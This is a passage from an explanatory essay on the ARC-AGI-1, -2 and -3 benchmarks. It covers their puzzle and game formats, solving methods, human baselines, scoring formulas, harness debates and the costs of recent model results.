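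Models have since become much better at unfamiliar programming. GPT-5.4's results in Brainfuck show that a newer model can work in a language where its usual patterns fail, at least when it can run its code and see the errors. But it did best by way of Python, where it could still use familiar patterns. Brainfuck also looks nothing like Python, so it is obvious from the first line that the usual patterns won't work. Karpathy's code, by contrast, was ordinary Python with an unusual design, and a standard component would have run without errors. A closer test of his complaint would be to give newer models working code with a sound but uncommon design, ask for a small addition, and count how often they replace the design with the standard one.

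## Novelty in static puzzles: ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

Karpathy's complaint is hard to turn into a fair test, because nobody outside a model's developer can tell how much similar code the model has seen. In 2019, Chollet tried to avoid this problem by writing new puzzles, which he published as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. A harder set in the same format, ARC-AGI-2, followed in 2025. People can solve the puzzles without training, but machines failed at most of them for years. The best systems now solve more than 90% of either set. They do this partly by working out rules on the spot and partly through preparation, in proportions that vary by method.

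### A puzzle and its solution

Each puzzle, or task, contains a few example pairs of coloured grids. The first grid in a pair is an input, and the second is the output that a hidden rule produces from it. The solver then receives another input and must produce its output with every cell correct. Chollet and colleagues report a median of three example pairs and allow two attempts at each test input. A grid has at most 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours, which a computer receives as the digits 0 to 9.

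This small invented task has the same form, with 0 as the background:

```
          Example 1    Example 2    Example 3    Test

Input     2 2 0 0      0 3 0 0      8 0 0 0      0 0 6 6
          2 0 0 0      0 0 0 0      8 0 1 1      0 0 6 6
          0 0 0 5      0 0 4 4      8 0 0 0      0 0 0 0
          0 0 0 5      0 0 4 4      8 0 0 0      9 9 9 0

Output    2 2 0 0      0 0 0 0      8 0 0 0
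          2 0 0 0      0 0 0 0      8 0 0 0         ?
          0 0 0 0      0 0 4 4      8 0 0 0
          0 0 0 0      0 0 4 4      8 0 0 0
```

In every example, one of two objects disappears. A solver might guess that the upper object stays, which fits example 1 but not example 2. The guess that the wider object stays fits both but fails in example 3, where the 8s form a column one cell wide. In all three examples, the object with more cells stays. The test grid has four 6s and three 9s, so the answer keeps the 6s in place and replaces the 9s with 0s.

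### Four obstacles to preparation

Chollet gave every task a different rule, so a solver can't reuse the whole solution to one task on another. The rules still share parts, such as finding, counting or reflecting objects, so a new task is often a new combination of familiar parts, like an assignment in Skill-Mix.

The small number of examples is a second obstacle. An image classifier may see thousands of pictures of cats, but three pairs of grids are far too few for ordinary network training. Chollet also restricted the tasks to core knowledge, so that solvers would not need language or facts about the world. The public training tasks are meant to expose a system to all the core knowledge it will need, so some preparation is part of the design.

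Contestants submit a program that runs on a private test set without internet access, while companies' own models run on the semi-private set.

### What ARC-AGI-2 changed

The tasks in ARC-AGI-2 are more complex than those in ARC-AGI-1, and Chollet's team intended them to have greater generalization difficulty. Jeremy Berman, in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, describes them as needing more steps of reasoning. The public evaluation, semi-private and private sets contain 120 tasks each. ARC Prize calibrated these sets to within about one percentage point of one another in difficulty, so if a system does much better on the public tasks than on the hidden ones, contamination probably raised its public score.

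Human testing also became more thorough. Only two people had tried the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1. They scored 97% and 98%, and between them they solved every task. For ARC-AGI-2, the team recruited members of the public, had between two and ten of them attempt each task, and kept only the tasks that at least two people had solved.

This shows that some people can solve each task, but not that a typical person can. A task that eight out of ten people failed would still qualify. The average test-taker scored 60%, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). Berman says that smart people can get every task right in a batch of 100. A machine that scores 60% therefore matches the average participant but is well below what a group of people can do together.

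### Searching for a program

In 2020, the best method in the first public competition was to search for a short program that turned every example input into its output. Designers write a library of grid operations, such as "split the grid into objects", "pick the object with the most cells" and "draw it on an empty grid". The computer then tries chains of operations on the examples. The three operations above, in that order, solve the invented task described earlier. A library of 100 operations allows a million chains of three but 10 billion chains of five, so the search soon runs out of time. More time doesn't help if the library lacks an operation the task needs.

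The top score in that year's competition was 20%. No neural network entered scored above 1%, and the language model GPT-3 solved none of the public evaluation tasks. *ARC-AGI-2*, the benchmark's own paper, points out that language models had grown more than 10,000-fold by early 2024, yet the best score had reached only about 34%. Growth on that scale had greatly raised scores on many other benchmarks, which suggests that ARC-AGI-1 evidently measured something those benchmarks missed.

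A program searcher starts with a fixed set of operations and looks for a way to combine them once it receives the task. By Chollet's standard, the operations are priors that belong to its developers. Search can also work alongside a neural network. Case and Danger combined their program searcher, AlexNot, with NVARC, the neural system that won the 2025 competition, and the combination scored 31.53% on the ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. The gain from adding search was probably small, since Nguyen and Trinh's *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) measured an average of 28.96% for NVARC's released model alone, and repeated runs of identical NVARC configurations had a standard deviation of about two points.

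### Training on the puzzle itself

Progress had stalled until 2024, when test-time training raised scores. This method takes an already trained network and trains it further on the examples of each new task. If a task has three example pairs, the software hides the output of one pair and has the network predict it from the other two. Repeating this for each pair gives three practice tasks. Rotating and reflecting the grids gives eight versions of each, or 24 in all, and swapping colours gives many more. Rotating the grids may change the direction of the rule, but the same rule still applies to every pair within a practice task.

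The ARChitects, the team that won in 2024, used a language model that wrote grids as text. After training the model on a task's examples, their software collected several candidate grids by following every continuation whose probability was above a cutoff. It then rotated and reflected the task and favored the candidates to which the model still assigned a high probability. The ARChitects scored 53.5% on the private set of ARC-AGI-1. Another team, MindsAI, scored 55.5% but was ineligible for the prize because it did not release its code.

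This is learning at test time, but it also depends on earlier training. Nguyen and Trinh note that the highest-scoring competition systems of 2024 and 2025 had trained on generated tasks as well as Chollet's. NVARC trained its model on 3.26 million samples before the contest, then trained it again on each hidden task, and scored 24.03% on ARC-AGI-2. CompressARC, the small network trained only on the puzzle it is solving, scored 4%. The earlier training probably explains much of that difference, but NVARC's model is also about 50,000 times larger, which may explain some of it.

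### o3 and longer reasoning

In December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored more than 75% on ARC-AGI-1. The Decoder reports that Chollet called this "a surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities". Earlier that year he had told Patel that language models were largely limited to retrieving known patterns, so the result contradicted his expectations.

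A model like o3 adapts to a puzzle through its written reasoning, without changing its weights. The effect of this reasoning is easier to measure in a later open model, Qwen3.8-27B, which ARC Prize tested on ARC-AGI-2 at several levels of reasoning effort. Nguyen and Trinh report that it scored 22.8% at the low setting and 42.4% at the highest. The weights were the same both times, so the additional gain of about 20 points came from work the model did on the task. But the model learned how to reason productively in training, and the scores don't measure how many similar puzzles that training included.

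### Refinement loops

By 2025, many solvers used a refinement loop, in which software has a model write a possible solution, tests it on the examples, reports the errors to the model and requests a better version. On the invented task, a model might first write a program that keeps the wider object. That program would pass examples 1 and 2 but fail example 3. Given that error, the model might switch to counting cells, and the software would then run the corrected program on the test grid.

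Programs can be checked reliably because they give the same output every time and the correct outputs for the examples are known. Berman first used Python programs for this reason, but he later switched to instructions in English. A language model has to follow those instructions, so an error can come from the instructions or the model. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) lists Berman's English version at 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2 and Eric Pang's system, which writes Python and saves useful pieces of code for later tasks, at 26.0%. When Berman wrote, the best language models scored 16% without such loops.

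ARC Prize (2025) verified a larger gain from a loop that the company Poetiq built around Gemini 3 Pro. These were some of the leading ARC-AGI-2 results at the end of 2025:

| System | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| NVARC, within the competition's limits | 24% | $0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro in Poetiq's loop | 54% | $31 |

Poetiq's loop added 23 percentage points at about 38 times the cost. It builds a new program for each task by trial and error on the examples, which is more than retrieving a stored answer. In Chollet's scheme, the loop and the model together are the intelligent system, and the finished program is the skill program. Still, ARC Prize holds that a loop helps only where the underlying model already knows the field, and it describes the loops it had seen as specific to one domain.

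### From 24% to 91% in a year

The contest's final year for ARC-AGI-2 ended in December 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Yi-Chia Chen, who competed under the name Fields Model, scored 91.25% on the private set, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. Three other teams passed 85%, the target for the grand prize. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) adds that the system ran offline, so it could not have called a commercial model.

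Computing power was also tight. Nguyen and Trinh describe the limits as four graphics cards for twelve hours, or about two minutes per test grid. Under the same limits, their own entries' scores varied widely with the model and method. They raised NVARC's model from an average of 28.96% to 33.06% with more training and better scheduling. Qwen3.8-27B went from 26.81% to 44.03%, mostly because they changed how it used its time on each task. A larger open model, which could write programs and check them on the examples, reached 56.67%. These scores are from the semi-private set, which ARC Prize calibrated to match the private one.

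Faisal attributes the year's progress to symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation, but doesn't explain how Chen's system works. The score alone can't show how much the system worked out on each task and how much it had already learned in training. But all the winning solutions are open source, so other researchers can remove the earlier training or the adaptation and measure how well the system still performs.

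Contestants could not have tuned their systems to the private tasks by submitting repeatedly. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* explains that the public standings show semi-private scores during the contest, and the private scores decide the winners at the end. Teams get a lot of feedback from the semi-private set. Nguyen and Trinh alone report 189 runs on it. A team that keeps the best of many versions will keep some that were merely lucky on those 120 tasks, but that luck does not carry over to the 120 private tasks.

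Commercial models have scored slightly higher on the semi-private tasks. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 94.2% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 93.8%. On ARC-AGI-1, ten entries since June 2026 have the same score, 98.5%, so the benchmark can no longer separate the leading models. These entries may all be failing the same few tasks, in which case those tasks could be ambiguous or faulty.

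### Practising on millions of similar puzzles

A private test set keeps specific tasks out of the training data, but it can't keep out similar ones. In a few minutes, a programmer could write a generator for the invented task that places two objects of different sizes on a grid, deletes the smaller one for the output, and repeats this any number of times with new shapes and colours. The re-arc collection contains such generators for the ARC-AGI-1 training tasks. Another project, BARC, had a language model write generators for new rules. *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a team that produced more than 2.3 million tasks this way to train a fairly small language model.

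A hidden task may still have a rule that no generator has produced, but a system that has practised on millions of tasks knows the format, the usual parts of a rule and the common ways of combining them. In Chollet's terms, the developers have raised the system's priors, so the same score indicates less skill-acquisition efficiency. The people tested on ARC-AGI-2 had no such practice. A trained system that matches their score is as skilled at these puzzles but may not learn as quickly.

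NVIDIA, whose researchers built NVARC, names synthetic data as one of three ideas behind NVARC's victory. Nguyen and Trinh's results are less encouraging. They built 12,000 rules, checked that each behaved differently from the rest on a fixed set of grids, and used them to generate 95,993 tasks. Further training on 1,920 real ARC tasks raised the average score of NVARC's model from 28.96% to 31.72%, but when they added all the generated tasks to the real ones, it scored 28.61%.

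One likely reason is that the generated tasks did not resemble the real ones closely enough. The generated input grids were about twice as large, with a median of 750 cells compared with 361 in the public evaluation set. The output had the same shape as the input in only 10% of the generated pairs, compared with 70% of the real ones. NVARC's model had already trained on millions of generated samples, so the experiment shows only that another large batch doesn't necessarily help, not that such tasks are useless. If close resemblance matters most, a benchmark is most vulnerable to this kind of training when its public and hidden tasks come from the same source. Chollet and colleagues make this argument about ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. They calibrated the public and hidden tasks of ARC-AGI-2 to be alike, which makes scores comparable but also makes the public tasks better practice for the hidden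 ones.

#### What the colour code shows

The clearest sign that a commercial model had been exposed to the benchmark is still Gemini 3 Deep Think's unprompted use of the benchmark's colour code, such as magenta for 6. Nothing about the digit 6 suggests magenta, so the model must have learned the code somewhere. It must also have inferred, from the layout of the numbers alone, that the code applied.

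It could have learned the colours without seeing the hidden puzzle, because the public tasks have been online since 2019, along with pictures, solution code and articles that use the same colours. Training on the public tasks is allowed, and anyone who had practised on them for an afternoon would know the colours too. Knowing that 6 is magenta also gives no information about the rule of a new task. The observation shows familiarity with this kind of puzzle, but not how many points that familiarity added to the score.

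An experimenter could estimate this by shuffling the digits, so that every 7 in a task becomes a 3, for example. Most rules would still hold, because few depend on a particular colour. A model that works from the examples should do about as well as before, while one that relies on its memory of the usual format should do worse, much as GPT-4 did in base nine.

A simpler method is to compare a model's scores on public and hidden tasks. According to The Decoder, Poetiq found that many language models do significantly worse on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 than on the public ones, which suggests that some of the public tasks were in their training data. This comparison can detect memorization of particular tasks but not training on similar ones, which raises both scores. ARC Prize responded in 2026 by changing the kind of task, introducing games in ARC-AGI-3.

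### The intended rule or a shortcut

A correct grid doesn't show which rule produced it. In the invented task, a solver could ignore the objects, count the digits and keep whichever is most common apart from 0. This shortcut gives the right answer on all three examples and the test. The two rules can give different answers only when separate objects share a colour. Suppose the test grid also had two 9s in the top left corner, one above the other. The block of 6s would still be the largest object, but the grid would have five 9s and four 6s, so the shortcut would wrongly keep the 9s.

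Some shortcuts lower the score. Nguyen and Trinh warn that a program can reproduce every example and still fail on the test. But a shortcut that happens to work on the test grid goes unnoticed, and most tasks have only one or two test grids. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) explains that solvers get a second attempt because some tasks are truly ambiguous. The second attempt also makes shortcuts harder to detect, because a solver with two rival rules can submit an answer from each without finding out which is right.

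Task designers can make shortcuts less likely to succeed. Nguyen and Trinh accepted a generated task only if 12 simple solvers failed on it, including ones that copied the input, swapped colours or cropped the grid. They also required each rival rule to be wrong on at least two of the task's six pairs. The rivals were up to eight known rules that behaved most like the intended one, plus every rule that differed from it in a single part. About 70% of the rules they tried yielded a task that passed all their checks. These checks rule out the shortcuts on their list, but a solver may find one that isn't on it. Chollet's puzzles have a different safeguard, which is human testing. The testers' success shows that people can reach the intended answer, but not that a machine giving the same answer reached it the same way.

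Systems that write programs are easier to examine because a researcher can read the program and run it on new grids. Generators can produce any number of new pairs for a known rule. A program that counts digits would fail as soon as the generator placed two objects of one colour on the same grid. When a model returns only a grid, a researcher can ask it to state its rule, but the stated rule may not be the one that produced the answer. Testing the model on many new grids with the same rule avoids this problem.

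Using a shortcut is different from recalling a pattern. A solver that resorts to counting digits after seeing three examples may have worked out that method on the spot, even though the designer intended a different rule. It has gained some skill at an unfamiliar task, but its method will work on fewer new grids than the intended rule would.

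## Novelty in games without instructions: ARC-AGI-3

When two rules both fit what a solver has seen, a game lets the solver make a move to test them, while a static puzzle offers no further examples. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, has 135 small games without instructions. Players have to work out both how each game behaves and what counts as winning. No leading model reached 1% on the hidden games at release, but one scored 100% in November. The rise is harder to interpret than it looks, because the harness around a model can multiply its score and because the scoring doesn't penalize thinking.

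### The games

Each game shows a grid of up to 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. Each game allows some or all of seven actions: five keys, an undo, and a click on any cell. Nothing changes between moves, so quick reactions don't help. A language model receives the grid as text and a short prompt to win, with no explanation of how.

*Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a game called LS20, in which the player carries a symbol to a goal, where it has to match a target. Some objects on the grid rotate the symbol, and others change its colour. The player has limited energy and can refuel at stations, but each station works only once. Players discover these rules by playing. One AI agent assumed that it could reuse the stations, went back to an empty one and ran out of energy. In a later level, the object that rotates the symbol moves, so the player also has to time contact with it.

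According to *ARC-AGI-3*, every game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far. The designers could assume only core knowledge, so they left out letters, numbers, recognizable objects such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go". Players in Dubey's experiments had relied on recognizable objects to work out what to do first.

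The designers also wanted to prevent wins by luck. Their software mapped the states a player could reach in a level and estimated how often random moves would win. The limit was one win in 10,000 attempts, with some allowance for tutorials. Random play wins the first level of LS20 about once in 355 attempts.

Of the 135 games, 25 are public, 55 are semi-private, and 55 are fully private. Unlike the hidden tasks in ARC-AGI-2, the hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly use different mechanics.

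### Testing whether two games differ

The foundation's novelty test, under which two games are too similar if one program can solve both in at most half the combined length of separate solutions, is a rough way to measure shared algorithmic complexity. If H(A) and H(B) are the lengths of the shortest programs that solve each game, and H(A, B) is the length of the shortest program that solves both, then

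shared complexity = H(A) + H(B) − H(A, B).

A pair of games fails the test when the shared part is at least half of H(A) + H(B).

Suppose two games each need a 600-line program, and 300 of those lines are the same. A joint program needs 900 lines instead of 1,200, which is only 25% shorter, so the games count as different even though they share half their code. Games of unequal size pass the test even more easily. If one needs 400 lines and the other 800, the joint program needs at least 800 lines, so it can be at most a third shorter than 1,200. The smaller game's program could be entirely contained in the larger one's, and the games would still pass. Real programs are rarely as short as possible, so a joint program may also save space through tidier code, which makes the test somewhat stricter in practice.

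The comparison also covers only pairs of games within the benchmark. The designers tried to avoid resemblances to existing video games, but a language model has probably read the code of many puzzle games with switches, limited energy and moving obstacles. The same calculation could compare a new game with one the model already knows, which would be close to Chollet's generalization difficulty.

### Scoring by moves

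The benchmark's score is RHAE, or Relative Human Action Efficiency. It compares the number of moves a player makes with the number made by people who were also new to the game. For each completed level,

level score = min(1.15, (human moves / player's moves)²).

An unfinished level scores zero. The game score is a weighted average in which the first level has a weight of 1, the second a weight of 2, and so on:

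game score = (1 × S₁ + 2 × S₂ + … + n × Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n).

This average can't exceed the weighted share of levels that the player completed. The benchmark score is the mean over all games.

In a game with five levels, for example, a player who finishes every level in twice the human number of moves scores (1/2)² = 0.25 on each, or 25% for the game. A player who matches the human count on the first four levels but never finishes the fifth scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) / 15, or 66.7%. The first player has learned the whole game but scores less than half as much as the second. The foundation squares the ratio to penalize players who try moves blindly, but squaring also penalizes players who understand a game and play it clumsily.

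Published versions of the formula apply the cap of 1.15 at different points. The April 2026 version of *ARC-AGI-3* caps the ratio and then squares it, which would allow a level to score up to 1.32, although the paper states a maximum of 115%. Zeng and colleagues square the ratio before capping it. ARC Prize's current documentation does the same, so that is the rule in force.

The difference matters only for a player that uses fewer moves than people on some levels and more on others. If it earns the maximum on the first four of five levels, it can still score 100% for the game while taking about 20% more moves than people on the last level, or 68% more under the formula in the April paper.

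### What "humans score 100%" means

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) summed up the launch results as "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The foundation paid nearly 500 members of the public to play the games in a test centre in San Francisco. Usually about ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them completed every level, so the human score of 100% does not mean that everyone who tried a game finished it.

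ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that 145 of 342 attempts (42%) at the 25 public games ended in a complete solution. All ten people who tried the game r11l finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried bp35 did. The completion rate is probably lower for the hidden games, which are harder.

The human move count for a level is the median among people who completed it. This excludes players who got stuck earlier, so the baseline for late levels reflects the more successful testers. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published records that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

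momom2, in *momom2's shortform*, calls the launch comparison "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose their measure to get the result they wanted. As a criticism of the 100%, this is fair. The figure follows from how the foundation selected the games and defined the baseline, so it couldn't have come out any other way. But the gap was real. An average tester's 48% is nearly a hundred times the best model's score at release, and the difference between public and hidden games is nowhere near large enough to account for that.

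The completion rate may also understate what people can do. Testers received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session and only $5 more for each game they finished. Players had about 20 minutes per game, but half of the unsuccessful attempts lasted less than six, so people must often have given up early. However, the foundation excluded people who rushed through games with little effort, which raises the completion rate.

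### From under 1% to 100%

Sources differ on the models' scores at release. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives 0.37% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.26% for GPT-5.4, 0.25% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.00% for Grok 4.20. The April version of the benchmark's paper gives the same models 0.40%, 0.20%, 0.50% and 0.10%, which puts Claude Opus 4.6 first instead of Gemini 3.1 Pro.

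In between, on April 14, the foundation loosened the scoring, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). It changed the human baseline from the second-best player to the median one and raised the cap on a level's score from 100% to 115%. Looser scoring can't explain every difference, since it would not have lowered GPT-5.4's result. The amounts are tiny in any case. If every hidden game had six levels, a score of 0.5% would equal finishing the tutorial at human speed in about six of the 55 games and completing nothing else.

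These are the main official results since then, all on the semi-private games. The standard harness is the same for every company. The last column gives the best score under any harness the foundation accepts, where that is higher than the standard harness score.

| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Best official score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | — |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | — |
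| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | — |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize reports that in one September run with OpenAI's own settings, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The foundation found that a leading model that understands a game's mechanics generally plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected move counts to still distinguish people from machines even after machines could finish the games.

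Competition entries improved as well. Tufa Labs won a preview contest in 2025 with 12.58%. Its entry used a small network to learn which actions would change the picture, then relied mostly on trial and error. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won again in December 2026, with 72.56%. Nobody claimed the $700,000 grand prize.

Good results on static puzzles don't guarantee good results in these games. In the official table from ARC Prize, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 and 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scores 81.7% and 2.6%. Either the games require something that the puzzles do not, such as deciding what to find out next, or practice on similar tasks raised the puzzle scores considerably, or both.

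Practice could have helped with the games too. Zeng and colleagues list when each model's training data ends. In their table, which runs to September, no model whose data ends before the benchmark's release scored above 8% on the semi-private games. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, whose data ends after the release, scored 30.2% and 62.7%. This is suspicious but only weak evidence that practice helped, because later models are better at almost everything, and the hidden games use mechanics that are mostly absent from the public ones.

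### The case for a bare harness

The standard harness gives every model the same prompt and no tools. It passes the model's visible replies on to the next turn, so the model can write notes for later turns. The foundation argues that a generally intelligent machine should need no special help, because people who walk into the test centre manage without it.

A harness can also contain the answers. To show this, the foundation released one that replays human solutions to the public games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where anyone can submit results on the public games, lists a "Human Intelligence Harness" at 95.3%. Such a score reflects only what people know about the games.

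The same worry applies to less extreme harnesses. Before launch, the foundation hired researchers to build general harnesses around three public games, LS20, FT09 and VC33, and then tested the harnesses on public games the researchers had not seen. In a variant of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University, but in BP35 it scored 0.0% with or without it.

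The foundation drew two conclusions from this pair of results. The first is that the models could read the grids and use the controls well enough, since Opus nearly mastered TR87 once it had a good strategy, and this seems right. The second is that success with a harness doesn't carry over from seen games to unseen ones, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. TR87 wasn't one of the three environments the researchers worked on, although The Decoder's launch article describes it as known, so the Duke harness carried over to one unseen game and failed on another.

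Opus scored nothing on BP35, while at least ten of the 14 human players completed six or more levels. So although BP35 is among the hardest public games for people to finish, its difficulty doesn't excuse the failure. The harness evidently lacked something that even the early part of the game requires. Two games are too few to tell how often this happens.

### OpenAI's reply

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in July, which surprised people because the same model had done original mathematics. OpenAI credits it with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about covering the links of a network with loops so that each link lies on exactly two loops. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called the game score "scandalous" compared with results like that.

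OpenAI blamed much of the low score on two features of the standard harness. GPT-5.6 Sol reasons privately before it replies, and the harness discarded this reasoning after every move. The model could see its earlier moves and brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work the game out again each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest part of the record once it exceeded 175,000 characters.

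OpenAI then ran the public games with two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from turn to turn. The other, called compaction, summarizes old material instead of deleting it. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

Neither setting contains any information about the games, so neither adds to the system's priors in Chollet's sense. Letting a model remember its own thoughts supplies none of the solution, unlike a harness that replays human moves, which supplies nearly all of it. Chollet made a similar distinction, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports. He ruled out harnesses designed for the benchmark or filled with knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings that any customer can use. He acknowledged that different settings for different companies could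 make comparisons less equal, but considered this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

The foundation now publishes both kinds of result. It still holds that a future general intelligence should succeed with the standard harness, where the model has to decide which notes to keep. Choosing what to keep is a real ability, but GPT-6 Astra's scores suggest that the harness measures it in an odd way. Astra scored 17.5% with reasoning set to "low" but 35.2% with reasoning switched off. This is probably because a model that can't think privately does its working in the visible reply, which the harness keeps. With OpenAI's settings, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every level of reasoning, including none.

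The standard harness also favors some companies' models over others. Claude Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points with the standard harness but trails it by two when each model has its best settings. The standard harness removes retained reasoning, which lowers scores more for models trained to rely on it.

Memory does not explain all of GPT-5.6 Sol's trouble. Even with both settings on, it scored 38.3%, below OpenAI's estimate of 48% for the average tester. In the games, the model had to choose what to investigate before it knew its goal, whereas a mathematical problem comes with a stated goal and a solver can work on it for hours without gathering new facts. *ARC-AGI-3* had suggested more broadly that reasoning models do well when their training covers the field and they can check answers exactly, as in mathematics.

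### A harness that supplies a method

Zeng's team obtained much larger gains with a harness, also called Schema, that gives the model a way of working but no solutions. The model writes a program that predicts the next grid from the current grid and an action. The harness runs this program on every move so far and reports where its predictions were wrong. Once the program predicts all of those moves correctly, the model can use it as a simulator to search for a winning series of moves without acting in the real game. The harness then plays the chosen moves one at a time and stops as soon as a result differs from the prediction.

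In LS20, for instance, a model's program predicted that the symbol would stay orange after a certain move, but the symbol turned blue. That left the program accounting for 138 of 139 recorded moves. After the model added a rule about colour, the program accounted for all 139, and a search found a 15-move plan for the level.

With Schema, Claude Fable 5 scored 99.2% on the public games, compared with 58.7% in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, where it could also write notes and run programs. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.7% with Schema, far above its score with retained reasoning and compaction. Fable 5's training data end in January 2026, two months before ARC-AGI-3's release, so it could have read about at most the few preview games. Its score is therefore good evidence that a model can master these games without earlier exposure.

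The team also tested Claude Opus 4.8 with parts of the harness removed, on the ten public games that take people the most moves. The model scored 72.9% with the full harness, 62.3% without the check against past moves, 59.2% without the planning tools, and 58.8% with notes in prose instead of a program. The score fell most, to 52.4%, without the rule that stops play after a wrong prediction, because the model carried on with plans based on a mistake.

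Zeng and colleagues conclude that leading models can already understand unfamiliar surroundings and need only the right harness to use that ability. A supporter of the bare harness could answer that predicting, testing and revising are a large part of learning. Chollet counts learning strategies as intelligence, and here people supplied the strategy.

The strategy has also helped outside ARC-AGI-3. On DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules, GPT-6 Astra at medium effort won 19 of the 21 public games with Schema and 11 without it. But these games also have exact rules, and a method that depends on predicting the next screen perfectly would be less useful where the same action can have different results.

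NVIDIA (2026) reports a similar increase, from 30% to 100%, for Claude Opus 5 inside its AVO agent system. The 100% is for the public games, but the 30% appears to be Opus 5's official score on the hidden games, so the comparison may exaggerate the gain.

Newer models have begun to come up with the method themselves. When the foundation gave GPT-6 Astra a place to run code, the model built its own tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote a route finder, then added a module for combat, another for moving patrols, and a script that compared its predictions with what happened. It also scored 99.9% on the hidden games without these tools, so Schema's method is no longer necessary for a near-perfect score. The foundation had expected useful ideas from harnesses to become part of the models, as written reasoning did when it went from a prompting trick to a standard feature.

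### Moves, computing and money

RHAE counts only actions that reach the game, not thinking or searching a simulator. The search that found the 15-move plan in LS20 added nothing to the count, although it examined 2,496 positions, more than any human tester could examine in their head.

This makes a low move count harder to interpret, because players use moves both to discover the rules and to carry out a plan. In another level of LS20, a model without planning tools started with a program that had correctly reproduced all 252 recorded moves. It then took 233 moves to finish, while the full harness took 65. Both had good knowledge of the rules, but the extra moves would divide the level's score by almost 13 if the cap didn't apply. GPT-6 Astra's advantage over people may also come from better planning as well as from learning the rules sooner. A tester could separate the two by recording how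 many moves a player makes before it can predict the results of its actions.

According to the foundation's published figures, the computing for Astra's 99.9% score cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games. Human testers cost about $12.78 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game they finished. If they finished the hidden games as often as the public ones, the human cost was roughly $35 per finished game, about a tenth of Astra's cost per game.

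ARC Prize also makes a much more lopsided comparison, between Astra's price and the cost of the electricity a human brain would use, which it puts at less than a tenth of a cent per game. Astra's price covers hardware, staff and profit as well as power, so we can learn little from this comparison about which is the more efficient learner.

With the standard harness, Astra scored higher and cost less at maximum effort (62.7%, $26,098) than without private reasoning (35.2%, $49,791). Presumably a model that thinks longer wastes fewer moves and so rereads the game's history fewer times. Harness design can lower the cost further. The community leaderboard lists Sergey Rodionov's coding agent with a reported score of 99.0% on the public games for $400 in total, or $16 per game, close to the cost of a human attempt.

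A test should count whichever resource is scarce. Moves are the better measure when each action is slow or dangerous, as in a laboratory experiment or with a robot near people. Someone deciding whether to use a machine instead of a person will care more about money and time. Combining these measures into one number would hide the differences, so the foundation's practice of plotting score against cost seems better, even if headlines usually mention only the score.

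### After the games

The foundation calls Astra's result meaningful progress but doesn't consider it proof of artificial general intelligence. All the games have fixed rules and a designed ending, so a player has to discover the goal but never has to decide which goals are worth having. ARC Prize is considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system makes better AI systems.

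Faisal reports that the next benchmark, ARC-AGI-4, is due in the first quarter of 2027. It targets what the organizers call the invention gap, with tasks that require a new idea, not just known ones. Grading such tasks will be difficult. In ARC-AGI-3 the designers know the rules of each game, so software can recognize a win. If the designers of an invention task already know the idea that solves it, the task measures whether a machine can rediscover that idea. They could instead set problems that nobody has solved but whose solutions a computer can check, such as finding a proof or a faster algorithm. But then there would be no human baseline, and a score of zero might mean only that the problem has no solution.

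## The argument that most real work is repetitive

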